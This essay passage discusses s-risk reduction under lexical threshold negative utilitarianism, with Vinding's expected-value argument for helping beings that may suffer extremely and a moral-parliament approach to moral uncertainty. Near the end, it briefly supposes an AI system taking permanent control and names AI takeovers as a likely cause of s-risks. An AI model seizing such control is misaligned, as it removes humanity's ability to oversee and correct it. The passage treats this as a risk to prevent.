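Preventing conflicts between AI systems is good on all three views, because they could destroy a flourishing civilisation as well as cause torture. The same is true of keeping powerful AI out of the hands of sadists and making political institutions more stable. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* adds that many non-consequentialist theories also value preventing disasters with huge numbers of very badly off victims. Much of this work already depends on people with other priorities. Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* says that many promising technical measures would have to go through AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety research community.

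Training more people to study s-risks is also useful on all three views, as long as it doesn't take too much from other work. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) announces a second round of its introductory fellowship on s-risks and a planned expansion of its research in 2026.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, is a harder case. It could prevent extinction and some conflicts, so a total utilitarian has strong reasons to support it. DiGiovanni doubts that it reliably reduces s-risks. It could give a cruel ruler control of a powerful system, make near misses more likely, or serve people who don't care about digital minds. Someone who accepts LTNU has to weigh these dangers against the suffering that an uncontrolled AI system might cause, and might favour some kinds of alignment research over others.

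The views disagree most about work that helps humanity survive without changing what survivors do. The 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives disaster shelters and preventing deadly pandemics as examples. It also describes making sure that a superintelligent AI shuts down by default after a thousand years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would stop the AI from causing suffering for millions of years.

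### A billion beings or a million

Giving extreme suffering lexical priority can mean helping beings that probably cannot suffer that badly. Vinding makes this point against critics who say that such priority means ignoring everything except obvious agony. He uses the earlier choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10 percent chance of being able to suffer past the threshold, and a million larger ones, each with a 51 percent chance. In expectation, 10^8 of the small beings and 5.1 × 10^5 of the larger ones can suffer that badly, so helping the small beings is about 196 times as valuable. Someone who cared only about probable agony would round the 10 percent down to zero and the 51 percent up to certainty, and would mistakenly help the larger beings. Helping the small beings would still be better if their chance were only 0.06 percent.

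However, helping the small beings would probably make no difference to threshold suffering. Beings of the same kind are likely to have the same capacities, so we can assume that either all the small beings can suffer past the threshold or none can, and likewise for the larger ones. If the two questions are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that helping the larger beings would have been better, a 44 percent chance that neither group can suffer that badly, and a 10 percent chance that helping the small beings was right. Expected value still favours helping the small beings because, in that last case, it benefits a thousand times as many beings. Vinding accepts that expected value shouldn't be our only guide when our estimates may be badly wrong.

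The same reasoning applies to people and animals whose suffering is hard to see. Severe depression and paranoia may not be visible from outside, and a patient who wakes up in agony during surgery can look unconscious. Vinding thinks the uncertainty is greater for fish and insects, and greater still for new kinds of mind. This uncertainty also reduces the practical difference between a sharp threshold and a gradual one, since in both cases we can only estimate how likely a being is to suffer beyond the threshold.

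This answers the charge about obvious agony, but it justifies attention to mild suffering only because that suffering might be worse than it looks. If we knew that a billion people had mild headaches and nothing worse, then on this view relieving the headaches would matter less than a tiny reduction in the risk of torture. Vinding replies that helping people with mild suffering strengthens our commitment to preventing worse suffering. That may be true, but it makes relieving headaches valuable mainly as moral training, and most people think the headaches matter for their own sake.

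Vinding also rejects the claim that everyone would have to work on the same few causes. As more people worked on the best opportunities, other opportunities would become more valuable. A society trying to prevent extreme suffering would need knowledge ranging from mathematics to sociology, as well as better institutions and habits of cooperation.

### Partial confidence in a threshold

Most people who take LTNU seriously are not certain that it is true. Someone might be 10 percent confident in it and 90 percent confident in total utilitarianism. If they act on the view they find most likely, LTNU has no influence until their confidence in it passes 50 percent, and then it decides everything. It seems wrong for a small change in confidence to matter so much.

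Averaging the pair model's values across the views has the opposite problem, because even a tiny chance that LTNU is true then outweighs any gain in happiness. Rozas sees a similar danger in using expected value to guide work on s-risks, since even a very unlikely catastrophe becomes the top priority if it is bad enough. Rozas suggests people who find this unacceptable can still work on s-risks that are more likely but less severe.

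Averaging becomes even harder if the person also has some confidence in a view on which no gain could make up for losing humanity's future. They would then have two overriding priorities, which could conflict whenever a project helped humanity survive. Comparing these priorities would require an exchange rate between losing that future and adding a victim of torture, which neither view provides.

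The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests imagining a moral parliament in which each view gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. With 10 percent of the seats, the LTNU delegates couldn't force the others to give up 10^22 units of happiness to spare one victim. But they could offer to support work on survival in return for more work on AI conflict, which the total utilitarians also value. They would readily give up their votes on most other questions, which would concentrate their influence on preventing extreme suffering.

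The results of a moral parliament depend on its voting rules and on what happens if the delegates can't agree, and there is no obvious way to settle either. Still, it is the most sensible of these approaches for someone with partial confidence in LTNU, because it gives the view influence without making it decisive on every question. It would also probably recommend substantial work on s-risks, since many other delegates care about preventing them too.

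A related approach is to choose actions that are good on a wide range of views. DiGiovanni thinks this may favour preventing s-risks, because people agree much more that severe suffering is bad than they do about what makes a future good. MacAskill has argued that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction instead, so that later generations can work out which view is right. DiGiovanni replies that people may lose this opportunity even if humanity survives, because an AI system could take control permanently or settlers could spread too far apart to coordinate. Someone who accepts MacAskill's argument therefore also has a reason to prevent permanent dictatorships and AI takeovers, which are among the most likely causes of s-risks.

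Confidence in a threshold can also differ from confidence that extreme suffering should come first in practice. Someone who accepts only what Vinding calls lexicality in expectation might be 99.9 percent sure that the extreme suffering in our future will be worse than any physically possible amount of mild suffering. That person may have a firmer reason to put extreme suffering ahead of mild suffering than someone who is 30 percent confident in a threshold. But their view gives them no reason to think happiness can't offset extreme suffering, so they could still put humanity's survival first.
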